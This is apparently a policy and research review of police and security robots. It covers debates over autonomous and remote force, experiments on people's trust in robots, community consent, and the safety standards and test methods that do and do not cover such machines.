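The other argument for letting a robot decide to use force is that robots don't panic. Joh writes that fatigue and stress don't make military robots less accurate, and that the robots don't feel rage or a desire for revenge. A robot could also let a suspect shoot first, because a city can replace it. But a city can also replace a remote-controlled robot, whose operator has less reason to panic than an officer in the room. And a robot can't wait for the first shot if the suspect is pointing the gun at a hostage.

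In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), Asaro gives the most detailed case against autonomous force. He starts from police officers' special permission to use violence, which he ties to keeping the peace and protecting people from immediate threats. He concedes in his draft that engineers can already build a machine that aims and fires a gun or Taser with some accuracy. Making it fire only when force is necessary, proportionate and directed at the right person is far harder.

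To apply those tests, the machine has to judge whether someone can hurt others and intends to. People judge this from social cues that are difficult to program. A man reaching into his coat may be going for a gun or an identity card. Someone who ignores an order to drop an object may be deaf, having a seizure or holding a medical device. Asaro wants any such system to recognise people who need special consideration, including children, pregnant women and people with mental illness.

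Designers would also have to choose which rules to program. Asaro argues that a robot that followed existing American policies perfectly would be dangerous, because the policies themselves permit too much force. Judging the robot against what police actually do would set "a terrifying low bar". Someone who trusts current police rules more than Asaro does would reject this argument, but would still have to turn words such as "reasonable" into instructions precise enough for software.

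In the crisps incident in Baltimore County, reviewers cancelled the false alert within two minutes, but an autonomous drone with a Taser might have shocked the student before anyone opened the picture.

Police could require a human to approve each use of force by a robot. A person would then make that decision, as with a remote-controlled robot, but this only helps if the person has the time and information to judge the evidence.

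A machine that gets these judgements right more often than officers do would weaken most of Asaro's practical objections. But it wouldn't settle whether a machine should be allowed to hurt people at all, which he treats as a separate moral question. Nobody has published evidence of such a machine, so police have no good reason to allow autonomous force now.

### Rules, bans and a moratorium

Joh called for regulation in 2016, before police robots became sophisticated and cheap. She asked how much control humans should keep, how much force robots should be able to use, and how using robots would change what counts as reasonable. She also asked whether robots would deepen existing inequalities in policing and how the country could have uniform rules. In *Robocops Are Here*, Singer and Agawu (2016) also argued after Dallas that it was time to write rules.

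Others want an outright ban on police robots that use force. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason accepts robots for bomb disposal but argues that the law should prohibit machines from using force against people, because police will otherwise move from defensive to offensive uses. The digital rights group EFF opposes armed police robots even under remote control. It says police routinely over-deploy powerful new technologies in Black, Latino and immigrant communities that they already police too heavily. Better human control wouldn't resolve that objection, because it concerns where and how much police use the robots.

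The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on police use of force with robots, which could last until a task force has studied the subject. Police could not put a weapon on a robot for use against a person, use a robot in a way that is reasonably likely to injure or kill someone, or physically threaten anyone with it. The moratorium would cover both lethal and less-lethal force, even when a person controls the robot remotely.

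A separate rule would stop robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except to protect someone during search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. This matters because even an unarmed robot can detain someone if it is heavy and blocks a doorway. Joh imagines a swarm of small robots surrounding a suspect so that he can't leave.

Under these rules, the Dallas bomb would be illegal, as would sending a robot into a bedroom with tear gas. Police could still use a robot to carry in a phone, search a basement or follow an armed man upstairs, as long as it didn't threaten or obstruct him. Nearly everything Spot does in standoffs would remain legal.

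The Policing Project justifies the moratorium by arguing that armed robots are unreasonably risky for now, because oversight of American police is weak and the law often shields officers from liability. It also argues that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. The task force would review existing products, set standards for safety and accuracy, consult the communities most likely to encounter the robots, and propose legal changes, including ending immunity when reckless or negligent conduct causes injury.

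A moratorium on autonomous force would take almost nothing away from police, because they don't have a machine that they could responsibly use. Extending it to lethal force by remote control would rarely make a difference, but it could lead to deaths. When the Policing Project wrote its framework, American police had not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas, but another gunman like Johnson might shoot an officer whom a robot could have replaced. A city that wants to keep the option of remote-controlled lethal force should require a senior officer's approval, an imminent threat to a person and an independent investigation afterwards.

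The moratorium is hardest to defend for less-lethal force by remote control, because a robot with gas could sometimes replace an officer with a gun. The moratorium would also prevent police from collecting field data on whether this happens. Staged standoffs could supply some of the evidence in the meantime. If officers who operate robots in staged standoffs use less force than officers without robots and miss no more threats, a small trial would be reasonable, limited to armed standoffs and excluding crowds and traffic stops.

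## How do people respond to robots that guard or police them?

People often do what a robot asks, even when they have reason to doubt it. In one American experiment, students let an unknown robot into a locked dormitory, and in another, students followed a faulty robot through smoke. But people may comply with such robots without approving of them. In a survey about an armed guard robot, participants were lukewarm about using it almost anywhere except on military sites.

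### Letting a robot in

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a robot could get through a locked door by asking. On several evenings in March 2016, the researchers placed a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories. Signs told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and students had recently received an email about thieves who got in this way. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose what it said. When someone approached, the robot said hello and asked them to let it in.

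In some trials the robot stood inside and asked people to let it out. In others it carried a box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented, and said it was making a delivery.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, no disguise | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Enter, no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

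The disguise made people on their own much more likely to help, but it made little difference to groups, who mostly helped anyway. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who saw the box thought the robot was delivering cookies. That plausible purpose was enough to persuade most of them to help, although nothing about the robot proved it.

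Booth and colleagues say that individuals were as likely to help the robot enter as leave, but 26 people are too few to show this. Individuals could be anywhere from about 57 percentage points more likely to help it leave to 15 points more likely to help it enter, so the experiment can't show whether security concerns held anyone back.

Even a 19% success rate is bad for security, because an intruder needs only one person to say yes. If each person alone has a 19% chance of helping, a plain robot that asks five of them gets in 65% of the time. A robot carrying cookies gets in 94% of the time by asking just two.

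In 15 of the 72 trials, someone said the robot might be a bomb. People helped the robot in 13 of those trials and in 51% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Part of it may come from the interviews, because the researchers seem to have asked helpers what had worried them and the others why they had refused. Some helpers may therefore have thought of a bomb only afterwards. Booth and colleagues suggest that students who suspected a bomb assumed somebody else, such as a security guard, would deal with it.

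The researchers count every successful entry as overtrust, but people had other reasons to open the door. One student did it only to share the video on Snapchat. Trust probably played some part, because people who reported more trust in autonomous systems helped more often (correlation of 0.38).

Booth and colleagues also did not test a human stranger for comparison. They cite an American government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may therefore let a robot in out of the same politeness that lets human intruders in. If the attempt fails, however, the person who sent the robot loses it instead of getting arrested.

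A few students were more careful. One backed away and used another door 20 metres off. Another ran to the security guard, who knew about the study and let them both in.

### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives the fullest description of the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead them to a meeting room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

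The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, three left by the marked exit and two waited with the robot. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had seen it perform badly. The other 16 apparently took part in smaller variations, and 11 of them followed it. In some of these variations, an experimenter had told participants that the robot was broken, or the robot made obvious errors during the emergency. According to the paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only errors during the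 emergency persuaded people not to follow. Even then, some went where the robot pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The sample was small, so even if none of 13 people refused to follow a faulty robot, up to about a fifth of people in general might. The researchers also couldn't tell why people followed it. Participants may have seen the robot as an authority, but they may also have guessed that the fire was fake, wanted to be polite or thought that following was part of the experiment.

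Later results were less uniform. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which either one robot led people to an exit on the right or several robots pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
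|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

Other people's behaviour evidently matters a great deal, and the 2016 experiment had no crowd to contradict the robot. Danger may matter too. *The Development of Overtrust* points out that people in Robinette's earlier virtual tests did not follow a faulty robot either, and suggests that people at risk may want to pass responsibility to someone else. People at home may also find a robot on a screen easier to ignore. None of these figures reliably predicts how people would behave in a real fire.

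### When compliance helps and when it harms

Obeying an evacuation robot can save lives because people are often slow to leave a building. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Wagner therefore wants evacuation robots to look and act like authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures. He suggests they could also patrol a school during a shooting and tell people to take shelter.

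But an authoritative robot also makes a wrong instruction more dangerous. During the 2001 attack, people at the World Trade Center were told over loudspeakers to go back to their desks. If a robot raised the share of people who follow an instruction from 50% to 90%, 40 more people out of every 100 would follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

An attacker can also exploit this. Police lights and a sticker are easy to buy, and Booth and colleagues cite researchers who have taken control of commercial robots. A burglar could use a convincing guard robot to tell staff to leave a corridor before he enters it.

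The simplest protection is to take the decision away from passers-by. A robot that belongs in a building can identify itself to the door electronically, and residents can learn that no genuine robot will ask them to open it. Booth and colleagues think the trust shown by the students they tested may be fragile, and that a warning about robot intruders would reduce it. If a warning halved the cookie robot's 76% success rate, a repeat of the experiment with only about 26 people warned and 26 not warned would have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

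Evacuation robots have different requirements because people must act on their instructions at once. Robinette and colleagues conclude that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, so one that loses track of its position should stop pointing and tell people to follow the exit signs.

### What viewers thought of an armed guard

Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 online participants a two-minute video of a guard robot that could use force and asked what they thought of it. In the video, three men present their badges at a checkpoint, and the robot lets two of them through. It turns the third away, but he looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, announces that force is authorised and turns a high-intensity strobe light on him. The researchers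 deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

Participants rated the robot higher on ability than on benevolence, or concern for people's welfare. On a seven-point scale, women gave it 4.73 for ability and 3.11 for benevolence, while men gave it 4.30 and 2.62. Women were also more willing to rely on the robot (3.89 against 3.39), but this difference was small (r = 0.16). A randomly chosen woman from the study would be more willing to rely on the robot than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

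In contrast, *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) cites a study in which women were less receptive than men to patrolling police robots. Both results could be right, because a robot that checks everyone's badge at a gate is different from one that roams the streets with a camera. Zhu and colleagues note that women have repeatedly faced unwelcome surveillance by drones.

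Gallimore's participants also rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they would want such a robot in each of 11 settings. Government buildings and two military sites were the only settings to score above the neutral 3. A military installation scored 3.46, a police station 2.89, a college campus 2.57, a hospital 2.40 and the participant's own home 2.00.

Viewers' ratings of a video are weak evidence of how people would react in person. The strobe light could not dazzle viewers, and the researchers did not check whether they believed the robot could hurt anyone. All three visitors were men and the robot had a male voice, so male viewers may have found it easier to imagine themselves as the target. The study also had no version with a human guard, who might have scored the same 3 out of 7 for benevolence after shining a strobe light at a confused visitor.

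### Appearance and movement

In these experiments, a robot's apparent purpose strongly affected how people responded to it. The cookie box quadrupled the share of individuals who let the Turtlebot in, and several people in the staged fire said they followed the robot because of its lit-up sign. A human-like body may matter less. In the drone-warfare experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, a talking humanoid changed people's minds about as often as a plain text box did.

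Human features can still raise expectations. Booth and colleagues cite research by Waytz and others in which people expected a self-driving car to perform better the more human-like features it had. People might expect a police humanoid to understand an explanation or help someone who has collapsed. A button and the word "POLICE" on the K5 in Huntington Park were enough to mislead Cogo Guebara, and a face and two arms would raise expectations much further. A notice on the robot could say what it can't do, whether it is recording and whether anyone is listening.

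Robot arms have practical uses. When Wagner's group compared designs for evacuation robots, the one with a changing display and several moving arms gave the clearest directions. Wagner advises against childish designs, which might make people less likely to obey. A police force might want a friendly robot for giving directions and a stern one for clearing a building, and a single robot used for both jobs may do them badly.

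Researchers who test only a humanoid robot in a police cap can't tell whether people are reacting to its human shape or to the cap. To separate the two, they could test a humanoid and a wheeled robot, each with and without police markings, and compare how many people obey each version and what people believe it can do.

The way a robot moves also affects how safe it seems. In one study that Zhu and colleagues describe, people found robots that approached quickly more trustworthy than slow ones, but found humans more trustworthy when they approached slowly. People also stepped back or changed their eye contact more when a robot came too close than when a person did. The way people approach each other may therefore be a poor guide to how robots should approach people.

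Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that comes up behind a tired pedestrian on an empty street at night. It keeps a constant, supposedly safe distance behind her, then speeds up to overtake. The robot has followed its rules, but she may reasonably think something is stalking her and lash out. A patrol robot should instead cross the road or pass her early, with its lights on.

### Feeling fairly treated

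*Procedural justice* is how far people feel that an authority listens to them, respects them and treats them neutrally. Procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler did much to develop, predicts that people who feel fairly treated will more readily accept a decision that goes against them. A driver may resent a fine less if the officer listens to her reasons first.

A robot could seem neutral because it applies the same rule to everyone. Gallimore and colleagues suggest that women may have trusted the checkpoint robot more because they saw it as an objective guard that was less likely to exploit them. The robot also gave warnings before it used force. But a human guard could have asked the third man why he had come back, and the robot couldn't find out.

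People who think no one is controlling a robot may not try to explain themselves to it. At Harvard, 61% of those who believed a person was controlling the Turtlebot spoke to it directly, compared with 33% of those who thought it was autonomous. A guard robot that turns somebody away could therefore offer to connect them to a person, but this helps only if that person answers and can change the decision.

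People can also feel fairly treated when they have not been. Design Museum Foundation's *Abolish the Cop Inside Your (Designer's) Head* argues that policing uses procedural justice to legitimise itself. A robot that apologises warmly while turning away the wrong people might do well on a satisfaction survey, so a department should measure the robot's error rate separately.

An experiment could test whether people object to the robot itself or only to having no one to argue with. Human guards and robots would refuse people entry in the same words, sometimes wrongly, and half of the people could appeal to a supervisor. If fairness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point scale, detecting a half-point difference would take about 141 people per group.

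### Surveillance and where the robots go

Gallimore's participants were more willing to see the guard robot in a high-crime neighbourhood (2.74) than in a low-crime one (2.19). This may reflect a greater need for security. But the published results don't separate people who live in high-crime areas from those who don't, so some of the support may come from people who would never encounter the robot.

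Zhu and colleagues say that police robots have often patrolled low-income Black neighbourhoods, and that the affected communities had no part in developing them. They describe largely negative reactions in several American cities. Residents objected to the robots' cost, possible danger and futuristic appearance. Police did not always answer questions about the robots' purpose.

The backlash against the New York police's Spot robot in 2021 grew when officers took it to a public housing building in Manhattan. The protests delayed the robot's use but did not end it. Police may see a legged robot with a camera as a harmless way to look around a building, but residents who already feel watched can object to being observed, even if the robot never touches anyone.

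Williams and Haring argue in *No Justice, No Robots* that robots let people in power watch others who can't watch them back. A fixed camera does this too, but a robot can follow someone home. Police could at least publish where their robots patrol and for how long. If a district has 10% of a city's residents, 20% of its reported crime and 60% of its robot hours, crime alone doesn't explain the patrols.

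### The case for refusing to build them

Williams and Haring want American roboticists to refuse any collaboration with the police. Following the philosopher David Danks, they define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because of justified beliefs that the other party has suitable dispositions. They argue that roboticists should collaborate only with those they trust in this sense, and that nobody can justifiably trust American policing in this way.

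According to one account, collaboration between roboticists and police carries three risks. Police may misuse the robot, the partnership may give an institution a better reputation than it deserves, and students from communities that police have oppressed may stay out of robotics. A roboticist has to consider each risk for the individual officer, the department and policing as a whole, so a well-meaning officer in a good department isn't enough to justify collaborating.

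Their evidence about the institution is partly historical. They trace American policing to slave patrols in the South, the violent suppression of Mexican and Native residents in the Southwest, and the control of immigrant workers in the Northeast. They argue that the war on drugs continued this pattern by rewarding departments for arrests, mostly of Black and Latino people. They also doubt that reform can help, because police departments have little outside oversight. In the Los Angeles figures they cite, 5% of civilian complaints against the police succeeded, and no discrimination complaints did.

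Williams and Haring object even to developing bomb-disposal robots with the police. They accept that defusing bombs is good, but say that police can attach explosives to the same machine, as they did in Dallas. They also think a useful robot would help legitimise the police and increase police budgets. They would prefer to defund or abolish existing police organisations, then develop beneficial robots with other institutions, such as social work.

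The argument about misuse depends on roboticists being able to keep robots away from the police. Williams and Haring say roboticists can do this because most robots need specialised development. But they also report that the Pentagon had passed about 700 robots to police by 2016, and Spot is a general-purpose robot sold mostly to industry. If roboticists refused, they might slow the development of robots with Tasers or built-in face recognition, but police could still buy a robot with a camera.

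This objection doesn't answer the worry about reputation, which applies even if the police get their robots elsewhere. But that worry has to be weighed against the harm that refusing could do. Until another institution takes over bomb disposal, a worse robot means a technician may have to walk up to the bomb. Refusal would also leave more of the testing to manufacturers and the police. The Maryland drone trial and the Stockholm SWAT study both needed police cooperation, and both produced findings that manufacturers would probably have left out of their sales material.

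The historical case is about the United States, so it doesn't automatically apply to Singapore or Sweden, where a roboticist would have to examine the record of the local police. Someone who thinks American departments differ widely, or that reform sometimes works, could also accept the definition of trust and still build a bomb robot for one of those departments.

### The case for public consent

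The alternative is to let the people who will live with a robot decide whether to have it. Zhu and colleagues recommend involving marginalised communities in design. *Design Justice for Robot Design and Policy Making* (Ostrowski and Breazeal, 2022) proposes participatory methods for social robots and the policies that govern them. These methods include *design fictions*, imagined future products that people can discuss before anyone builds them. Residents might accept a police robot for disposing of bombs and carrying a defibrillator, but reject its use for face recognition and night patrols.

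This would keep uses that residents value, which a blanket refusal would give up. It would also bring out objections before a city spends its money. Laws in some American cities already require public approval of police surveillance technology.

A citywide vote may not be enough, though. Suppose 5,000 of a city's 100,000 residents live where the robot will patrol, and 80% of them oppose it. The proposal would still have about 60% support citywide if 62% of the other residents favoured it. A fairer rule would also require support in the patrolled neighbourhood, at least for routine patrols. A citywide vote is better suited to a bomb-disposal robot, which might be sent anywhere.

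Police also shouldn't treat compliance as consent. The students who held the door for a Turtlebot hadn't agreed to live with one, and a pedestrian who steps aside for a patrol robot may just want to get home. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of consent if people don't know who runs the robot or where to complain.

Williams and Haring would probably see consultation as one more reform that police can ignore. That is a fair worry if residents can only give advice. Residents' consent means more if approval expires after a year and an elected body outside the police can withdraw the robot sooner. Before each renewal, residents should see where the robot went, what it recorded and how often it was wrong.

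## Which technical standards cover these robots, and what do they leave out?

The main international safety standard for robots that work among people excludes those that exercise public force. The draft standard for legged and humanoid robots covers only robots in workplaces closed to the public. Private security robots are better covered. American test methods show well whether a bomb-disposal robot can climb stairs or search a room, but the operators in those tests are experts who know the tasks in advance.

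### What a standard is and when it binds

A technical standard is a published set of agreed requirements, definitions or test methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes most of the standards relevant to these robots. A committee first circulates a draft among its members. The national bodies then vote on a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting, and vote again on a final draft (ISO, 2026). Several of the relevant standards were still at these stages in 2026.

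Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. Under EU law, though, a manufacturer that follows a safety standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a *presumption of conformity* with the matching legal requirements. The European text of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) limits this presumption to the scope of the standard. A manufacturer can't claim it for a robot that the scope clause excludes, although a police force can still write the standard's requirements into its purchase contract.

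ISO sorts machine-safety standards into three types. Type A gives general principles, type B deals with one aspect of safety across many machines, and type C covers one kind of machine and takes precedence where the types differ. If no type-C standard covers a police robot, its manufacturer can still use type-A and type-B standards to look for hazards and build a reliable stop function, but these weren't written for patrol robots.

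### Risk assessment and reliable stops

ISO 12100 is the type-A standard for risk assessment. The manufacturer defines how and where people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards, estimates each risk and reduces the ones that are too high. The 2010 edition still applied in 2026. According to ISO, a third vote on its draft replacement closed on 14 September.

ISO 13849-1, whose latest edition dates from 2023, covers the reliability of safety functions, such as a protective stop. It grades them from performance level a to level e by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that the function would not work if someone needed it. Level d, the second highest, allows at most one such failure per million hours. Knightscope's 70 robots would run for about 613,000 hours a year if they never stopped, so at level d the fleet would have at most one dangerous failure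 about every 20 months. Level c allows up to three per million hours, or nearly two a year for the fleet.

This is a far higher standard than the 6 to 20 hours between failures in the early field studies. Engineers can meet it because a stop function has few parts and can be designed to halt the robot when one of them breaks. However, a good performance level doesn't show that the robot can detect everyone, since a sensor that scans above a toddler's foot may be working as designed.

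### The "public force" exclusion

ISO 13482 is the type-C standard for robots that share space with people. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and its scope clause excludes "military or public force application robots" (ISO, 2014). It also excludes flying robots and robots faster than 20 km/h. According to a note in the same clause, reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the safety principles can still be useful for the excluded robots.

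ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft revision that national bodies voted on in late 2024, repeats the exclusion word for word. The draft is otherwise much broader than the 2014 edition, because it covers professional as well as personal service robots. It should therefore cover a patrol robot that a shopping centre hires to watch its car park.

The scope clause doesn't define "public force". If it means physical force, the standard would exclude a robot with a Taser but not one that only gives directions. The German version of the scope, in ISO's *Robotics* (2024), suggests a wider meaning, because it excludes robots for exercising *öffentliche Gewalt*, or state authority. On that reading, the standard doesn't cover a police traffic robot even if it never touches anyone, but it may cover a private guard robot that blocks a doorway. The German wording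 doesn't settle the question, but it fits the phrase's position next to "military".

The draft also applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them falls within the scope. The K5 patrols both shopping centres and police sites, so its manufacturer could probably use the standard on the basis of the shopping-centre work. It is less clear whether the manufacturer would then have to assess the police use. A department that receives a certificate should check which uses the underlying risk assessment covered.

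The draft also sets no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, a large omission for a police robot that directs cars at a junction. It doesn't apply to robots made before its publication either, so it wouldn't cover a fleet already on patrol.

The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft stage by mid-2026, according to ISO's catalogue. In *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, the testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on an "EN ISO 13482:2026". A buyer should therefore ask whether a certificate refers to the 2014 edition, a draft or a published revision.

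### Robots that have to balance

Cutting the power is a safe response for most wheeled robots, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone. According to a proposal submitted to ISO for a new standard, no published or planned ISO standard dealt with this problem in industrial mobile robots.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in mid-2026. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around 2028. Novanta makes robot components and belongs to the standard's working group.

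Two parts of the draft's scope rule out most police work. The draft covers only workplaces "where the public is excluded or restricted from access", which leaves out the humanoids on the streets of Shenzhen. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, which would rule out a humanoid that copies the movements of someone in an exo-suit. A Spot that plans its own way around obstacles might count as partly autonomous, but the draft still wouldn't cover its use in a suspect's house, which isn't an industrial workplace.

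For robots outside industry, the draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. But ISO 13482 excludes robots used for public force, so it doesn't cover a police humanoid either. A manufacturer could still apply the balance requirements from one standard and the collision requirements from the other, and a city could ask for this in a contract.

A third project, ISO 25874, might eventually narrow the gap by setting safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The working draft, as ISO describes it, excludes "defence and military" but doesn't mention public force. It also excludes service robots that ISO 13482 covers. On an optimistic reading of this very early draft, police robots could be among the service robots left for ISO 25874 to cover.

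| Standard | Subject | Status in 2026 | Problem for police use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment | 2010 edition; revision in a third draft vote | General method only |
| ISO 13849-1 | Reliability of safety functions | 2023 edition | Good reliability doesn't mean good detection |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition; revision at final draft in mid-year | Excludes "public force" |
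| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in mid-year | Excludes places open to the public |
| ISO 25874 | Common robot safety requirements | Working draft | Scope may change |
| ISO 18646-5 | Performance tests for legged robots | July 2026 edition | Measures locomotion, not safety |

The last row comes from ISO's *Robotics* (2026). A performance test can help a buyer compare two robot dogs, but a robot that walks well can still endanger people near it.

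### Transparency, ethics and drones

Some hazards have little to do with collisions. IEEE 7001, a standard the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For a patrol robot, that might mean a bystander can find out what it is doing and an investigator can get a log of why it did it. Being able to find out what the robot was doing would have helped Cogo Guebara in Huntington Park.

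BS 8611, a British guide from 2016 that BSI revised in 2023, applies risk assessment to *ethical hazards* such as deception and loss of privacy. A police force could use it to examine whether a humanoid in a police cap misleads people about what it can do. But the guide is not binding, so a manufacturer can follow it and still decide that the deception is acceptable.

The American fire-safety body NFPA first issued NFPA 2400, its standard for drones in public safety work, as a 2019 edition. It covers how an agency sets up a drone programme, what its pilots must be able to do and how it maintains the aircraft. Unusually for this field, its intended users include police. It was written before one pilot could fly four drones from a control room, so a department needs further rules for that.

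UL 3300 is a North American product-safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It may suit a robot that greets visitors in a lobby better than one that follows intruders. China uses the prefix GB for its national standards and GA for those of its public security sector. A foreign buyer of a Chinese police robot should ask which of these standards the robot meets. All these standards are subject to revision, so a contract should name the edition.

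### Stairs, hurdles and parking-lot lines

Bomb and standoff robots have a large set of practical tests, which patrol robots lack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads their development, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* gives the total as more than 50 tests for remotely operated ground, air and water robots. Buyers have used the ground tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots.

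Each test has four parts. The *apparatus* is a cheap, repeatable version of a real task, such as a staircase. The *procedure* is a script for the operator. The *metric* is usually how many repetitions the robot completes and how long they take. A *fault* is any failure that stops the series, including a stuck robot or a software problem on the operator's controls. Such a test could have exposed the faulty laptop in the Stockholm SWAT trial before anyone took it on a mission.

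One of the simplest tests in ASTM's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) needs only a line on the ground and two obstacles. The operator drives the robot along the 24-metre line, around the obstacles and back, while an administrator marks each lap as a success or a fault on a score form. Other tests use ramps, gaps, hurdles and radio links without a line of sight. The test lanes come in different widths, with the 60-centimetre version representing homes, buses and aircraft.

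In ASTM's tests for response robots, the operator works out of sight and hearing of the robot, as she would on a real mission. The robot must also keep the same configuration throughout, according to a slide deck titled *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*. Otherwise a manufacturer could fit a heavy arm for the lifting test and remove it for the stairs.

*Ground Tests* (Jacoff, 2022), a set of slides by the programme's director, lists 39 ground tests, of which 20 were finished standards. The unfinished ones included tests of video and control delay, speech clarity and battery endurance, all of which matter in a standoff. ASTM published an endurance test in 2023, *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains*. The slides also show an early design for a test in which a robot has to avoid holes by itself. A K5 that had passed a similar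 test might not have fallen into the fountain in Washington.

### What thirty trials can show

NIST usually aims to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. On the score form, no faults in 10 runs, one in 20 or three in 30 is sufficient.

To see why three in 30 is enough, suppose a robot's true success rate is exactly 80%. The chance that it has three faults or fewer in 30 runs is:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30−k) ≈ 0.12

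A robot that only just reaches 80% would therefore do this well about 12% of the time, and a worse robot would do so less often. Three faults in 30 runs thus support a claim of at least 80% reliability with about 88% confidence. The same calculation gives:

| Result | Confidence in at least 80% reliability | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 faults in 10 runs | 89% | Yes |
| 1 fault in 20 | 93% | Yes |
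| 2 faults in 20 | 79% | Just short |
| 3 faults in 30 | 88% | Yes |
| 4 faults in 30 | 74% | No |

Testers can extend the series from 10 runs to 20 or 30 when faults occur, which gives the robot up to three chances to pass. Each of the three passing results exceeds 80% confidence on its own, which offsets the extra chances. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80% would pass at one of these points about 19.5% of the time, so the confidence for the whole procedure is almost exactly the stated 80%.

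A perfect score in 30 runs is also weak evidence of high reliability. If *p* is the true failure rate, the chance of no failures in 30 runs is (1 − p)^30, which drops to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. So 30 perfect runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is no higher than 9.5%, or nearly one run in ten. To support a claim of 99% reliability at the same confidence, a robot would need 299 runs without a failure.

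Whether 80% is good enough depends on how many tasks a mission combines. Suppose a search requires the robot to get through a door, climb a staircase, turn on a landing, search a room and keep its radio link. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and failures are unrelated, the whole search succeeds 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 77% of the time. NIST lets the sponsor of a test choose a stricter threshold, and a SWAT team sponsoring one should probably do so.

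The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real task. Thirty runs by one robot on one dry staircase are weak evidence about a wet staircase or another robot of the same model. NIST varies conditions such as light and moisture, but one at a time, so a robot that does well on dark stairs and on wet stairs could still fail on stairs that are both.

Test results also call for caution because they depend on the operator. Developers supply their own expert operators to capture the best possible performance. Police operators can take timed versions of the tests and score themselves against the expert. If the expert completes 20 tasks in ten minutes and a trooper completes nine, the trooper scores 45%, which is "proficient" (40–79%) in NIST's example categories. A squad that buys a robot based on the expert's results may get less than half that speed. NIST also describes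 these skills as very perishable, so a good score from last year may no longer be accurate.

### A patrol robot near children

A shopping centre can't determine from any of these tests whether its robot is safe around a toddler. It needs a risk assessment, which might go as follows for a robot weighing 136 kilograms, the same as the K5 that hit a child in Palo Alto.

The first step is to define the use. The robot patrols during opening hours, so it will meet children who run in front of it, hide behind it, hug it and try to ride it. All of this counts as foreseeable, even if the manual forbids it.

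The next step is to list the hazards and ways to reduce them. For most hazards, the draft revision of ISO 13482 puts safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. It makes sense for a sign telling people to keep their distance to come last, since toddlers can't read it.

| Hazard to a child | Safer design | Protective device | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel runs over a foot | Skirt that almost reaches the floor | Contact strip that stops the motors | Padded dummy foot, from every side |
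| Body hits a head | Low speed, soft shell at head height | Sensors that see low and close | Child-sized dummy with force sensors |
| Robot tips over | Low centre of gravity | Tilt sensor that stops movement | Pull on the top with an older child's weight |
| Child is trapped against a wall | Routes with wide gaps | A way to push the robot clear when it stops | Ask an ordinary adult to free a dummy |

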